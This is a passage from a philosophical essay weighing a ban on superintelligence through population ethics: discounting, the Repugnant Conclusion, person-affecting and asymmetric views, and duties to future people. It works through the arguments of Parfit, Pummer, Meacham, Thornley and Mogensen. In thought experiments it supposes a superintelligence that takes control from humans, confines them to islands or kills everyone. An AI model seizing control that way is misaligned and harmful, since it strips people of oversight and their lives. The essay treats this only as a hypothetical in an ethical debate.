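But even a "permanent" ban could be repealed. If governments repealed it after 10,000 years, humanity would lose only 0.001% of a billion-year future. On this view, the size of the loss therefore depends mainly on the chance that nobody ever repeals the ban. If that chance were 5% and only superintelligence could let people settle other star systems, the ban would have to lower the risk of extinction by about five percentage points to be worthwhile. Supporters who think superintelligence is very likely to kill everyone would still favor the ban. They should prefer one that later governments can lift, though, since it could give the same protection with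 less danger of lasting forever.

The loss from a ban would also be far smaller if people could settle the stars without superintelligence. If human scientists with lesser tools needed another 100,000 years, the loss would be 0.01% of a billion-year future, and the threshold risk would fall from nearly 100% to 0.01%. Because the answer depends so heavily on this guess about future engineering, anyone who uses Bostrom's argument for or against a ban should say whether and when they think people could settle the stars without superintelligence.

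Bostrom assumes that lives a billion years from now matter about as much as lives today, though he says his argument still holds with some discounting. It fails at the 3% annual rate used earlier. At that rate, each year of delay reduces the value of success by about 3%, so avoiding one percentage point of risk justifies a delay of about four months, not 10 million years.

Parfit thinks it is indefensible to count harms for less just because they happen later. At a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. He argues that distance in time matters no more in itself than distance in space. If you shoot an arrow into a distant wood and it wounds someone, it is no excuse that she was far away.

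Lloyd disagrees. He imagines a woman in a bunker who can stop only one of two missiles, one that will kill 5,000 people in five days and another that will kill 6,000 in seventy years. Many people tell him she should save the 5,000, and he concludes that nearness in time strengthens duties such as the duty to save lives. But one can accept this claim about what people ought to do and still agree that the 6,000 deaths would be the worse outcome. Lloyd also thinks that discounting is plausible only if the weight of future people never falls below some fixed minimum. If that minimum were a tenth, for example, Bostrom's conclusion would hardly change, because the loss would still be astronomical.

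### The repugnant conclusion

The main drawback of the total view is that it implies what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. On this view, however well ten billion or more people live, some far larger population would be better, even if everyone in it had a life "barely worth living" (Parfit, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*). For example, ten billion lives worth 1,400 units each total 14 trillion units, while twenty trillion lives worth one unit each total 20 trillion, so the larger population is better on the total view.

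The total view could count for or against a ban. Suppose that superintelligence would give 8 billion people 1,400 years each at twice the present quality of life, which is equivalent to 22,400 billion years of life at the present quality. On the total view, a ban would be better if it led to more than 160 billion people being alive at a time over the same 1,400 years, even at a tenth of the present quality. But a superintelligence that filled the galaxy with barely contented simulated minds would be better than either. Few people who hope for or fear superintelligence have anything like this in mind when they talk about a good future.

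The alternatives also have implications that are hard to accept. On the average view, adding people whose lives are very bad can improve the world, as long as everyone else's lives are worse still. Critical-level views lead to what Arrhenius calls the Sadistic Conclusion, that it can be better to create a few miserable people than many people who are glad to be alive. With a critical level of 40, adding 100 people with a welfare of 30 each makes the world worse by 1,000 units, while adding ten people with a welfare of −20 each makes it worse by only 600.

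The average view is also not a safe way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Tarsney and Thomas find that a large enough background population makes a general version of that conclusion harder to avoid on views of this kind too. Someone who rejects the total view because of the Repugnant Conclusion therefore still needs another way to compare populations of different sizes before she can say how large the impersonal loss from a ban would be.

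## Can a person-affecting view count people who might never exist?

Under a ban, the man who might have played tennis at 127 never exists. What he would have gained doesn't count on a narrow person-affecting view. It counts in full on the total view, but that view implies the Repugnant Conclusion. Several philosophers have looked for a theory between the two, in which the value of a future depends on what is good or bad for people, including at least some whose existence depends on the choice.

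### Can existing be a benefit?

Parfit was working on such a theory when he died. In 1984 he had answered the non-identity problem with an impersonal principle about the quality of people's lives. By 2017 he considered this a bad mistake, because many people think that duties to promote well-being must rest on what is good or bad for someone. He proposed instead that anyone who comes into existence with a life worth living receives an *existential benefit*. On his Wide Principle, an outcome is in one way worse if it benefits people less than another outcome would have, even if the people are different. Under the ban, the woman who dies in 2227 has 80 good years. Without it, someone else would have had 150, so the ban does less good for people even though it leaves her no worse off.

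The usual objection is that something benefits you only if you would have been worse off without it, and if your parents had never met, there would have been no you to be worse off. Parfit replies that most good things in life are not good only by comparison. A sports team is good only if it beats other teams, but a weightlifter's strength depends only on what he can lift. Friendship and a happy life are good for you in the second way.

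He supports this with the example of Sam, who would suffer for fifty years if he existed. Nearly everyone agrees that creating Sam would be bad for him, even though there would be no Sam to be better off if he never existed. If a terrible life can be bad for Sam without being worse for him than never existing, a good life can be good for him without being better for him than never existing.

In *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT (2024), explains that if existing can never be better or worse for a person than not existing, and no outcome is worse unless it is worse for someone, then creating Sam does not make the world worse. A defender of person-affecting views could say that existing can be worse for a person but never better, though they would then have to explain the difference.

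Parfit also objects to narrow views more directly, and his objection applies even to a weaker version, which says only that an outcome is in one way worse if it is worse for people. Suppose Mary would live to 70 and Kate to 50. One change would give Kate ten more years but replace Mary with Ruth, who dies at 25. A second change would then give Ruth five more years but replace Kate with Jill, who dies at 10. Each change helps the one person who exists both before and after it, and is worse for nobody. Even the weaker principle therefore favors both changes, which together reduce the total years lived from 120 to 40.

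Someone who accepts existential benefits can still give priority to people who already exist. Parfit imagines a choice between giving Jack, who is 70 and about to die, one more year of life and causing Jane, who would live to 80, to be born instead of Sally, who would live to 60. Parfit thinks the outcome with Jane is better, but he finds it fairly plausible that we ought to save Jack anyway, just as parents may save their own child instead of several strangers. Lawmakers could likewise put today's patients first without believing that later people's losses are smaller. Parfit warns that if every generation did this, each might leave the next with worse lives.

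### Better for each person or better for all

When two futures contain different numbers of people, one can benefit people more in total while the other benefits each person more. In 1984 Parfit considered only the total, and he rejected the wide view because it seemed to lead to the Repugnant Conclusion. His 2017 paper combines the two measures in the Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle, on which an outcome is in one way better if it benefits people more in total, and in another way better if it benefits each person more.

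When two outcomes are equal in either total welfare or welfare per person, the other measure decides which is better. It is better to have a million people at a welfare level of 100 than two million at 50, because the total is the same and each person has more. It is better to have two million at 100 than one million at 100, because the total is larger and each person has the same. But the principle gives no clear answer between a million people at 100 and two million at 75, because the first outcome is better for each person and the second has the larger total. Parfit leaves that case open. He does compare a million people at 1,000 with a hundred billion at 1. The second group has a hundred times as much welfare in total, but each person has a thousandth as much. He thinks the first outcome is better, and suggests that benefits to each person matter more than the total.

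In the earlier example, the total view implied that 140 billion people living for 80 years under the ban would be exactly as good as 8 billion living for 1,400 years with superintelligence. On the dual principle, a safe superintelligence is better, because each person lives 17.5 times as long.

The two parts conflict if longer lives mean fewer years in total. Suppose, with invented figures, that only 4 billion people live with superintelligence, for 1,400 years each. Each person still gets 17.5 times as many years as a person under the ban, but the total number of years is half as large. Parfit's remarks suggest that superintelligence would be better here too.

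However, greater benefits to each person cannot always outweigh a smaller total. In Parfit's case of the infertile people who live for a thousand years, each person lives 12.5 times as long as someone who dies at 80, but the total number of years lived is a thousand times smaller than if humanity lasted a million years. Parfit thinks it would be wrong to end human history this way.

One crude rule that fits both of his verdicts multiplies the ratio for each person by the ratio for the total. The million people at 1,000 win by 1,000 × 1/100, or 10 to 1. The 4 billion with superintelligence win by 17.5 × 1/2, or almost 9 to 1, while the infertile thousand-year lives lose by 80 to 1. But this rule is not Parfit's, and it brings back the Repugnant Conclusion, since two trillion people at level 1 would beat the million at 1,000. To block that result, Parfit suggests the further belief that no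 increase in the total can make up for a great loss in the quality of people's lives.

He submitted the unfinished paper on 1 January 2017 and died early the next morning, so he never worked out how to weigh the two parts. The paper also does not explain how to apply them to a gamble such as a launch. The principle therefore gives a good reason to care about longer lives, but lawmakers cannot use it to decide how much risk to accept for them.

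### The procreation asymmetry

Suppose you could press a button that made a woman called Eve appear on a distant planet, where she would have 60 happy years. Another button would create Zeke, who would suffer for 60 years. Most people think you have no duty to create Eve but do have a duty not to create Zeke, a pair of judgments known as the procreation asymmetry. Jan Narveson expressed half of it in the 1970s when he wrote that it is good to make people happy but morally neutral to create happy people.

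A common explanation is that Zeke would have a complaint if you created him, but if you don't create Eve, nobody exists to complain. Parfit answers that Eve would have reason to be grateful if you created her. He accepts that avoiding complaints may matter more than earning gratitude, but thinks the difference can only be one of degree.

Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, gives complaints and gratitude different moral roles. A *requiring reason* tends to make an act obligatory, while a *permitting reason* can only make it acceptable. If you could stop a boulder from killing a stranger only by losing your legs, the stranger's life would give you a requiring reason to help, but the loss of your legs would give you a permitting reason not to, so neither choice would be wrong.

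Pummer applies this to creating people. The suffering in a life gives a requiring reason not to create it, because the person could complain about that suffering. The happiness in it gives only a permitting reason to create it. Suppose Amy would have 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering. Her suffering counts against creating her, but her happiness is enough to make creating her permissible, though not required.

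Now suppose you could create Bobby instead, who would have 60 years of happiness and no suffering. Pummer thinks it would then be wrong to create Amy. Her happiness can justify creating her instead of nobody, but not instead of someone who would be just as happy. This solves the non-identity problem for cases like hers without implying that anyone has a duty to have happy children.

### Disease under a ban

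Suppose the woman who dies in 2227 spends her last two years in pain, and without the ban someone else would have lived happily to 150 without the illness. Her pain gives a requiring reason against the ban. Her 78 good years cannot offset that reason, because the other person would have had more happiness. So if superintelligence would have been safe, Pummer's view gives future people's illnesses weight against the ban, even though the ban made none of them worse off.

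Pummer leaves open whether such a choice wrongs the person who suffers. The woman can object to her illness but not to her life as a whole. The ban wrongs her if that objection is enough, and even if it isn't, the ban can still be wrong because of what she suffers.

Extra years of life are harder to handle than disease. Someone who lives to 150 will probably have more toothaches and bereavements than someone who dies at 80, so counting suffering alone would favor the shorter life. To avoid this, Pummer proposes that happiness can also *silence* suffering. If a person's extra happiness justifies creating him instead of someone else, the suffering in his life counts less, or not at all, as a reason against creating him.

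Pummer uses this in a case about vaccines. If a government doesn't invest in them, many future people will die at 40. If it does, an equal number of different people will live to 60, and will suffer somewhat more because they live longer. Pummer concludes that there is significant moral pressure to invest, as long as the added years are mostly good. Banning a safe source of cures would be like choosing not to invest.

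Pummer argues for silencing with a case in which pressing a button would save a man called Fred from breaking his toe and, as a side effect, create Amy, with her 60 happy years and six months of suffering. Without silencing, her suffering would outweigh Fred's broken toe, and you could permissibly let him break it. Pummer finds this implausible. But he isn't committed to the exact principle, and it looks somewhat tailored to the verdicts he wants. The disease-based objection to a ban doesn't need the principle, but the objection based on shorter lives mostly does.

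Pummer would allow someone to create a person with 40 happy years instead of a different person with 60, if neither life contained any suffering. To answer the objection that a short life is itself something to complain about, he imagines that opening his fridge for a slice of watermelon would bring a woman into existence. She would live for one contented day and die peacefully. If falling short of a normal lifespan counted heavily against creating someone, he would have to leave the fridge shut, which seems absurd.

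### Would it be better to have no successors?

Every future person will suffer at least a little. If suffering counts against creating people and happiness does not count in favor, it might seem best for humanity to have no successors.

Pummer's permitting reasons avoid the most extreme version of this result, so his view does not oblige people to let humanity die out. He thinks parents may have a child who will suffer a little, because the child's happiness makes that acceptable. He also thinks it is permissible to create billions of very happy people if one slightly miserable person would unavoidably exist too, and he suspects this holds even if that person would be extremely miserable.

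The view also doesn't oblige the present generation to prevent human extinction for the sake of future happiness. Suppose that a trillion later people would be happy and a million would have lives worse than no life. The happiness of the trillion can make it permissible for the present generation to have successors, but not obligatory. The million have no happiness of their own to make up for their suffering, so their suffering still counts as a requiring reason against having successors. On this view, if nobody alive cared what came next, ending the human race would be permissible.

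On Pummer's view, a launch that killed everyone would be terrible for the people it killed, but the happy lives it prevented would not make it any more wrong. Supporters of a ban who mainly fear losing humanity's future would therefore need another argument, such as one based on living people's wish that humanity survive. Pummer accepts this consequence about future happiness, but many people who share his judgment about Eve will find it much harder to accept when it concerns everyone who might ever live.

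### Matching people across futures

In *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, Meacham tries to restore the missing comparison by matching people in one outcome with *counterparts* in another, who count as "the same person" for moral purposes. He matches anyone who exists before the choice with themselves. He then pairs as many of the remaining people as possible, one to one, choosing the pairing that produces the least harm.

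On Meacham's theory, the harm to a person is the gap between how well off she is and the best that she or her counterparts would be in any available outcome. If she has no counterpart in some outcome, her well-being there counts as zero. The theory permits only the choice with the smallest total harm. Suppose the 14-year-old girl's child would have a well-being of 5 if she had one now, and the child she could have later would have a well-being of 10. Meacham treats the two children as counterparts, so having the child now does 5 units of harm and waiting does none, which means the girl should wait.

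A small example with invented numbers shows how Meacham's theory applies to the ban. Under the ban, 1,750 people are later born and live for 80 years each. Without it, 100 people are later born and live for 1,400 years each. Both futures contain 140,000 years of life, so they are equally good on the total view. Meacham pairs the 100 long-lived people with 100 of those born under the ban, each of whom loses 1,320 years by comparison, for a total harm of 132,000 years of life. The other 1,650 people have no counterparts, so the ban does not harm them. A safe superintelligence would harm nobody, so the theory forbids the ban.

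The main objection is that the pairing is artificial. The woman who dies in 2227 and her counterpart might have different parents, speak different languages and live in different centuries. It is hard to see why his long life should make her 80 years a loss to her. Pummer similarly objects to theories that combine two possible people into one subject, because "Amy and Bobby" is not a person and has no point of view from which to complain. Meacham admits that a critic might call his theory only "person-affecting-ish", but he thinks it should be judged by how plausible its verdicts are.

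Some of those verdicts are implausible too. In one of his own examples, a choice would create a happy person at level 5 and an unhappy one at −5. Under the theory, we should create neither, even if the happy person were at 5,000. The theory has no equivalent of Pummer's permitting reasons, so if some later people would have lives worse than no life, having no successors could be obligatory unless it harmed other people more. The theory also assumes that the chooser knows the outcome of each option, but nobody considering a launch knows this.

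### Thornley's arguments and some replies

Thornley rejects person-affecting views altogether, partly because of an argument by his colleague Tomi Francis. A hundred people already exist, and there are three possible outcomes:

- **A:** the hundred people are at welfare level 40, and nobody else exists.
- **B:** the hundred are at 41, along with ten billion others who are also at 41.
- **C:** the hundred are at 40, along with the same ten billion others, who are now at 100.

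B seems better than A, since it is better for the hundred and everyone else in it has a good life. C seems better than B, since the hundred lose one unit each and ten billion people gain 59. So C is better than A. But C differs from A only in having ten billion more happy people, so adding happy people makes the world better. If this is right, a failed launch would destroy something valuable besides the lives it took, and a ban that kept ten billion happy people from ever existing would also be a loss.

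A defender can say that B stops being better than A once C is available, because the ten billion are then worse off in B than they would be in C. Thornley finds this unconvincing. The ten billion are as well off in B as everyone else, and their missing out on C seems a strange reason to prefer A, where they never exist and the hundred are worse off than in B.

Other defenders, such as Pummer, make claims only about which acts are permissible, not about which outcomes are better. Thornley also argues against these views. Suppose you can create Amy at level 1 or Bobby at level 100. A narrow view of this kind permits either. Now add a third option, creating both at level 10. It seems wrong to create Amy at 1 when she could have had 10 and Bobby could have had a good life too. But it also seems wrong to create both at 10, since this lowers Bobby's level by 90 to give Amy a mediocre life. That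 leaves only Bobby at 100. So adding an option that nobody should choose has made it wrong to create Amy at 1, which was permissible before.

Thornley compares this to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie instead of blueberry. When the waiter told him there was also cherry, he switched to blueberry.

The comparison is unfair to views based on complaints. Amy's complaint depends on what else you could have done for her, whereas the taste of apple pie does not depend on the rest of the menu. Once someone can give her 10, she has a reason to object to getting 1. This explains why the new option matters, but it is still odd that Amy can complain about not getting an option that nobody should choose.

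Wide views require you to create Bobby at 100 instead of Amy at 1, but do not require you to create Bobby if the alternative is to create nobody. Thornley considers a case where you first decide whether to create Amy and later decide whether to create Bobby. A wide view permits either choice each time, so you could create Amy and then decline to create Bobby. That has the same result as choosing Amy over Bobby in a single step, which the view forbids. If the view also forbids the sequence, whether a couple may decline to have a child could depend on whether they had a less happy one years ago.

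One reply is to judge the whole plan at the start. While it is still possible to create only Bobby, you shouldn't plan to create only Amy. Once Amy exists, you can no longer create only Bobby, and she is no longer a merely possible person, so it is not surprising that the verdict changes. The same is true of Nora, the patient in 2160, once she exists. This reply answers the puzzle reasonably well, but it makes what is permissible depend on timing.

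In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley poses another dilemma using imaginary cases in which one person splits into two. He argues that person-affecting views either face versions of the problems that trouble impersonal views or turn out not to be very person-affecting.

### Never, now or in a hundred years

People can draw on more than one moral theory. Bostrom, replying to comments on his timing paper, suggested that the person-affecting view might be one component of a more plausible complex view, or one caucus in a "moral parliament". It therefore helps to know where the theories agree.

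Suppose there are three options: never build superintelligence, build it now with a 20% risk that everyone dies, or build it in 100 years with a 5% risk. People alive now have 40 years left on average without it and 1,400 after a successful launch. Building now gives them 0.8 × 1,400, or 1,120 expected years. If they die at a constant rate of one in 40 a year, about 8% of them will still be alive in 100 years, and waiting gives

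40(1 − e^(−2.5)) + 0.95 × 1,400 × e^(−2.5) ≈ 146 years

The other views need assumptions about later people: 8 billion people are alive at all times, humanity lasts 100,000 years under a ban and a million after a successful launch, every year of life is equally good, and people born under the ban live for 80 years. The average view also counts 100 billion past people, who lived for 40 years on average. For the wide view, the table uses Parfit's dual principle and weights each outcome by its probability, which Parfit did not do. For the asymmetric view, it uses Pummer's version and assumes that nobody's life is miserable overall after a successful launch, that happiness silences the suffering in good lives, and that the risk of being killed matters only because of the years people would lose.

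| View | Never build | Build now, 20% risk | Build in 100 years, 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Worst: 40 years per living person | Best: 1,120 years | Second: 146 years |
| Wide | Worst, both in total and for each person | Second on both | Best on both |
| Asymmetric | Wrong: worst for the living, and later people stay ill | Permissible | Permissible only if more happy future lives can justify the cost to the living |
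| Total | Worst: 800 trillion life-years | Second: 6,400 trillion | Best: 7,600 trillion |
| Average | Worst: about 80 years per person | Second: about 1,110 years | Best: about 1,310 years |

On these assumptions, all five views rule out "never", but they differ on waiting. The average living person loses 974 expected years from the hundred-year delay. On the total view, the same delay gains 1,200 trillion life-years, because it raises humanity's chance of a million-year future from 80% to 95%.

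The disagreement does not depend on the figure of 20%. If the risk in 100 years is 5%, the narrow view favors building now unless the present risk is above about 90%, while the total view favors waiting unless the present risk is about 5% or less. The two views therefore conflict for anyone who puts the present risk between about 5% and 90%.

The asymmetric view gives no definite answer about waiting because Pummer does not say how strong the permitting reasons are. He considers a choice between saving 100 living people for certain and taking a one-in-a-billion chance of creating 10²⁰ happy ones, and declines to settle it by multiplying the probability by the number of people. Waiting raises the same question on a larger scale, namely whether a higher chance that trillions of happy people will exist can excuse letting most living people die before the launch.

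The narrow verdict is, if anything, too favorable to waiting. Of the 146 years, about 109 come from the 8% of people who live to see the launch. In reality, the risk of death rises with age, and hardly anyone alive today would survive another 100 years without new treatments. For most living people, a hundred-year delay would therefore be about as bad as a permanent ban.

The total view rejects "never" only on the assumption that superintelligence would help humanity last ten times as long. If humanity would last a million years with or without superintelligence, a ban would provide 8,000 trillion life-years, more than either launch would. The narrow view would still favor building now, because its figures do not depend on how long humanity lasts.

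## Do duties to future people count for a ban, against it, or neither?

Suppose governments allow superintelligence in 2030, and it takes control from humans and confines them to a few islands. Omar is born on one of them in 2190. His life is good on the whole, with friends and enough to eat, but he has no say in how he lives, and he dies at 50 of an illness that doctors could have treated in 2030.

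Omar would never have existed without the launch, so the launch did not make him worse off. If the woman who dies in 2227 has no complaint against the ban because she would never have existed without it, Omar has none against the people who launched superintelligence. Supporters of a ban can't use the non-identity problem to dismiss her complaint and then appeal to his, and superintelligence enthusiasts can't do the reverse.

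Nora's and Omar's situations differ in two ways. First, the non-identity problem arises only for lives worth living, and a bad launch seems more likely than a ban to leave people in conditions worse than death. Those people could complain of having been born at all. Second, Nora could blame the government of 2160 for refusing to lift the ban, but no human decision keeps Omar on his island. Unless an AI can itself wrong people, he can blame only the people who launched it.

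If launching a superintelligence kills everyone in 2030, no one will be born afterwards who could have a complaint, even though this is the worst outcome for humanity.

### Risks that fall on later people

A launch could also go wrong much later. Polly, who is killed by toxic waste at 40, comes from a variant of Parfit's Risky Policy. In his version, a community chooses an energy policy that slightly raises its standard of living for two centuries and then causes a catastrophe that kills and injures thousands. The victims have lives worth living, and none of them would have existed under the safe policy. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit compares the community to a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste. The tank leaks two centuries later and does the same damage, but his laziness does not affect who is born, so the victims would have existed and escaped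 the harm if he had checked the tank.

According to a principle Parfit calls Wrongs Require Victims, a choice can't be wrong if we know it will be worse for no one. On this principle, the technician did wrong but the people who chose the Risky Policy did not. Parfit rejects the principle, and is inclined to think the objection to the Risky Policy is just as strong as the objection to the technician's laziness.

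Parfit also considers whether the community is like a drunk driver who makes you lose a leg. The driver is to blame even if the injury later keeps you out of a war in which you would have died. But the driver could not have known that, whereas the community knows in advance that its policy will be worse for no one. So he considers what else the community could have done. He imagines a second 14-year-old girl, who will become sterile within a year. If she has a child now, she gives him a poor start in life, as the first girl does. But she could never have had a child with a better start, and there seems to be no objection to her choice.

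If safe superintelligence is impossible, the woman who dies in 2227 is like the sterile girl's child, because nobody could have had a longer life in her place. Lawmakers can ban a launch, but they can't make one safe just by allowing it. The people who launch the system that confines Omar, by contrast, can always choose not to launch it.

Kumar thinks the Risky Policy wrongs later people even if the catastrophe never happens. Although they would not have existed without the policy, he argues that it still put them at risk, because a risk depends on the evidence people have when they choose. Suppose doctors tell a couple to take a drug for six months before conceiving, because otherwise their child might have severe birth defects. The couple ignore the advice and have a healthy child. Tests then show that the child never carried the dangerous mutations. Kumar says the couple still put their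 child at risk and were lucky.

On this account, a reckless launch could wrong people who live happily to 150, just as a speeding driver wrongs a child whom the car misses. Whether a launch is reckless towards later people depends on what they stand to gain. The community in the Risky Policy endangers later people to raise its own living standards slightly. By contrast, with the figures used earlier, a launch with a 20% risk of killing people at 40 would raise life expectancy in 2227 from 80 to 128, so people then would have much less reason to object.

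Kumar also explains that whether future people can have complaints matters because people usually think that what they owe one another takes priority over making the world better in general. If nobody could wrong future people, a politician could more easily argue that present workers' jobs come before slowing climate change. In the debate over a ban, the same priority would favor both sick people who want cures now and everyone who doesn't want a launch to kill them.

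### What would be wrong with extinction?

Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too young. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen points out that extinction seems to be different because nobody outlives the dead. On the total view, this is terrible because so many happy lives never happen. Other explanations of why it is bad don't rely on the interests of people who never exist.

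Samuel Scheffler asks you to imagine that you will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after your death. He thinks many people in that situation would lose much of their reason to do things like search for a cure for cancer. If he is right, living people depend on there being later people for much of their reason to do such things, and extinction would be bad for the living even if it didn't shorten their lives.

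A sudden launch fits this explanation less well, because nobody would have to live with the knowledge that humanity was about to end. Scheffler's defenders can answer that a person's project may fail without her knowing it. If a launch kills everyone a week after a scientist finishes her life's work on malaria, that work will have achieved nothing.

Johann Frick thinks humanity has value for its own sake, as natural wonders and great works of art do. People who value a cathedral want to preserve it, but this doesn't commit them to building as many cathedrals as possible. Likewise, someone can think humanity's survival is important without thinking it's important to fill ten trillion star systems with people.

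On Frick's view, much depends on which choice gives humanity the better chance of surviving. Suppose, as before, that humanity under a ban faces a one-in-1,000 chance of extinction each century, and that a successful launch would cut this to one in 10,000. If the launch carries a 20% risk of extinction, humanity is more likely to survive under the ban for about the next 25,000 years, and less likely after that. So even someone who cares only about preserving humanity has to decide how far ahead to look. She should probably prefer a ban that later governments can lift, since they might find a much safer way to launch long before then.

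Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, the contractualist who denies that anyone owes merely possible people a justification, gives extinction less special importance. She lists four things that might be wrong with it: it prevents people from being born, ends civilization, brings pain or death to those alive, and traumatizes them. She thinks only the pain, death and trauma count in deciding what people owe one another. On her view, a launch that kills everyone would therefore be wrong because of what it does to the people it kills. If a safe superintelligence made people so content that they all freely stopped having children, she would have much less to object to, but Frick would still think something precious had been lost.

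Some philosophers reply that contractualism itself does not rule out a claim to be brought into existence. But people who would exist only under a ban could make the same claim.

These accounts support the case against a dangerous launch more than the case against a ban. If humanity survives under a ban, the scientist's malaria research still saves people, and whatever is precious about humanity remains. For later people, the main loss under a ban is the better lives that never happen. So the case against a ban depends heavily on whether people have a duty to bring about those lives.

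### Does the better future have to be the obligatory one?

People are often free to do less good than they could. A nurse is allowed to spend her savings on a holiday instead of donating them for mosquito nets. Sometimes it is even wrong to bring about the best outcome, as when a surgeon could save five patients by killing a sixth for his organs. So even if a permanent ban would make the future vastly worse, it might not be wrong.

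Some philosophers think that when the stakes are high, people's rights and personal freedoms tend to matter so little in comparison that one ought simply to choose the best option. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, calls this the Stakes Principle and argues that it is false. If it is true, the enormous value of the future could make pursuing it obligatory.

His counterexample is T. M. Scanlon's Transmitter Room. Jones lies trapped under equipment at a television station, receiving painful electric shocks. We can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match, which has an hour left. Many people think we should free him no matter how many viewers this annoys. But each viewer's enjoyment is worth something, so with enough viewers, the total value of an uninterrupted broadcast should exceed the value of ending Jones's pain.

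One could reply that freeing Jones is simply the better outcome. Mogensen responds that it seems better to leave Jones in pain if we can instead relieve slightly milder pain in a much larger group, and better still to relieve even milder pain in an even larger group. If we continue, we eventually reach a vast number of people who merely miss some football. Each step is an improvement, so sparing the viewers must be better than freeing Jones.

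Mogensen argues that the same series doesn't show that we *ought* to leave Jones in pain, because we can have a duty to choose A over B and B over C without having a duty to choose A over C. For example, you ought to divert a runaway train so that it kills one person instead of five. You also ought to let it kill the five rather than stop it by pushing that one person into its path, which would leave her with a life barely worth living. If these two duties implied a third, you ought to divert the train at her, killing her, rather than push her. That is plainly false, since she would be better off alive.

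Limits on adding up small benefits conflict deeply with a duty to make the far future go best. Heikkiken thinks supporters of this duty would do better to argue against the limits than to modify their view to fit them.

But a cure for cancer matters more than a football match. The example could still apply to a ban if a tiny chance of a cure were only a trivial benefit to each future person. Mogensen rejects this reasoning because it would favor saving one dying patient over vaccinating a whole population, even if the vaccine would save millions. He therefore rests his case about the future on the non-identity problem.

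### Hiroko's choice

Like Wilma, Hiroko can have a blind child now or wait and have a different child, who can see. Mogensen accepts that waiting would be better but suggests that Hiroko has no obligation to wait.

Mogensen considers two other choices she might face. She could permissibly have a blind child if her only alternative were no child, and she could permissibly have no child if her only alternative were a sighted one. Why, then, would it be wrong to have the blind child instead of the sighted one? It can't just be that waiting is better, because having a sighted child is plausibly better than having none, yet she isn't obliged to have one. Nor can it be that forbidding her to have a blind child would be too demanding when she could have no other, because Mogensen supposes that she would be equally content with any of the options.

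Harman's explanation is that Hiroko could have provided similar benefits without the harm. Mogensen replies with the case of a doctor who can save only one of two patients, one of whom would have a painful recovery. The doctor has no duty to choose the patient who would recover without pain.

This shifts the burden of proof, as Mogensen intends, but it doesn't prove his point. He admits that permissions, like duties, aren't always transitive. You may break a promise to meet a friend for lunch in order to risk your life saving a stranger, and you may play video games instead of risking your life. But you may not break the promise in order to play video games. Pummer's later view also supplies the kind of explanation Mogensen asks for. On that view, happiness can justify creating a child instead of nobody, but not instead of an equally happy child who would suffer less.

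A single child is a small matter compared with the whole future, so Mogensen needs another step. He argues that if Hiroko may choose the less happy child once, she may presumably do so every time she faces the same choice, and may plan to do so in advance. With enough repetitions, the total loss can be as large as we like. But permission to do something once doesn't always extend to doing it every time. Someone may decline any particular request for charity without being free to decline every request for the rest of her life. A lawmaker who votes for a permanent ban is making a choice on the scale of the whole series, so applying Mogensen's argument to the ban depends heavily on this step.

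Mogensen's argument is more persuasive about lives that are already good. Most people who think Hiroko should wait to avoid having a blind child don't think she should wait to have one with unusually sharp senses. He suspects that no standard of normality could justify this difference, but he also notes that most improvements to the distant future would make good lives better. Living to 150 instead of 80 is an improvement of that sort, unlike curing the leukemia that kills a boy at nine. The intuition that one ought to choose the healthier child is much stronger in the leukemia case.

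Mogensen proposes the Non-Requiring View to explain how something can be better without being obligatory. On this view, the goodness of a happy life can justify creating it but can never require anyone to do so. He pairs this with a requirement not to create lives that are worse than nothing. But happy lives can justify creating some miserable ones, so people need not end humanity just because a few of their descendants will suffer terribly.

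Mogensen's view resembles Pummer's but has different implications for a ban. Pummer counts the suffering within a good life as a reason against creating it, whereas Mogensen judges each life as a whole. The woman who dies in 2227 has a good life despite her cancer, so on the Non-Requiring View nobody was required to create someone healthier instead. A permanent ban could therefore forgo immense value without wronging her or breaching any duty to make the future better.

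By the same reasoning, people today have no duty to prevent extinction for the sake of the happy people who would otherwise live. Someone who uses Mogensen's view to excuse a ban can't also support the ban by saying that people today are *obliged* to ensure a flourishing future.

### The reply from climate change

Greaves and MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), defend a more cautious principle:

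1. When the stakes are very high, people ought to choose one of the best options, provided that this violates no serious moral constraint and requires only a comparatively minor personal sacrifice.
2. The most important decisions people face today are like this.
3. So in those decisions, people ought to choose one of the best options.

Greaves and MacAskill's claim that high stakes create duties allows that some acts, such as torture, might be wrong however much good they would do, and that people may save their own children first. As evidence for the claim, they mention a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War. One soldier makes almost no difference to any particular person's prospects, yet he may have had a duty to fight because so much depended on the outcome. They concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people,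 so this reply doesn't fully answer the Transmitter Room.

Their reply to the non-identity argument is stronger. Governments clearly ought to fight climate change. Most of the expected damage falls on people not yet born, and any serious climate policy affects which people are born. If future people's welfare created no duties when a policy affects who exists, governments could ignore most of that damage.

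Defenders of Mogensen might say that the duty comes from the damage to people now alive, or to children who would have been born anyway. To exclude both, suppose a gas now in use is harmless until 2300 and then makes farming much harder for a thousand years. Replacing it would cost each living person a penny. If governments kept using it, everyone alive in 2300 would owe their existence to that choice and would have a life worth living. It is still very hard to believe that the choice would be permissible. Someone who agrees should conclude that people can have duties concerning future lives even when breaking those duties would leave nobody worse off.

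Those duties might still be limited. The gas makes future lives worse than lives today, as in Greater Depletion, whereas a ban could leave future people better off than we are. Few people feel as strongly that it would be wrong to leave people in 2300 twice as rich as we are when they could have been ten times as rich. So the climate example supports a duty not to spoil the future more clearly than a duty to make it as good as possible.

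*In Defense of Stakes Sensitivity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a different objection in reply to the philosopher Charlotte Unruh, who denies that there is a general duty to do the most good. The post describes someone who could, without any sacrifice, press a button to send a robot lifeguard to a drowning stranger. Refusing to press it just because one prefers to support music would be appalling. The post adds that good people don't just ask what duty requires of them. Even if lawmakers have no duty to choose the better future, they would need some reason for choosing a worse one.

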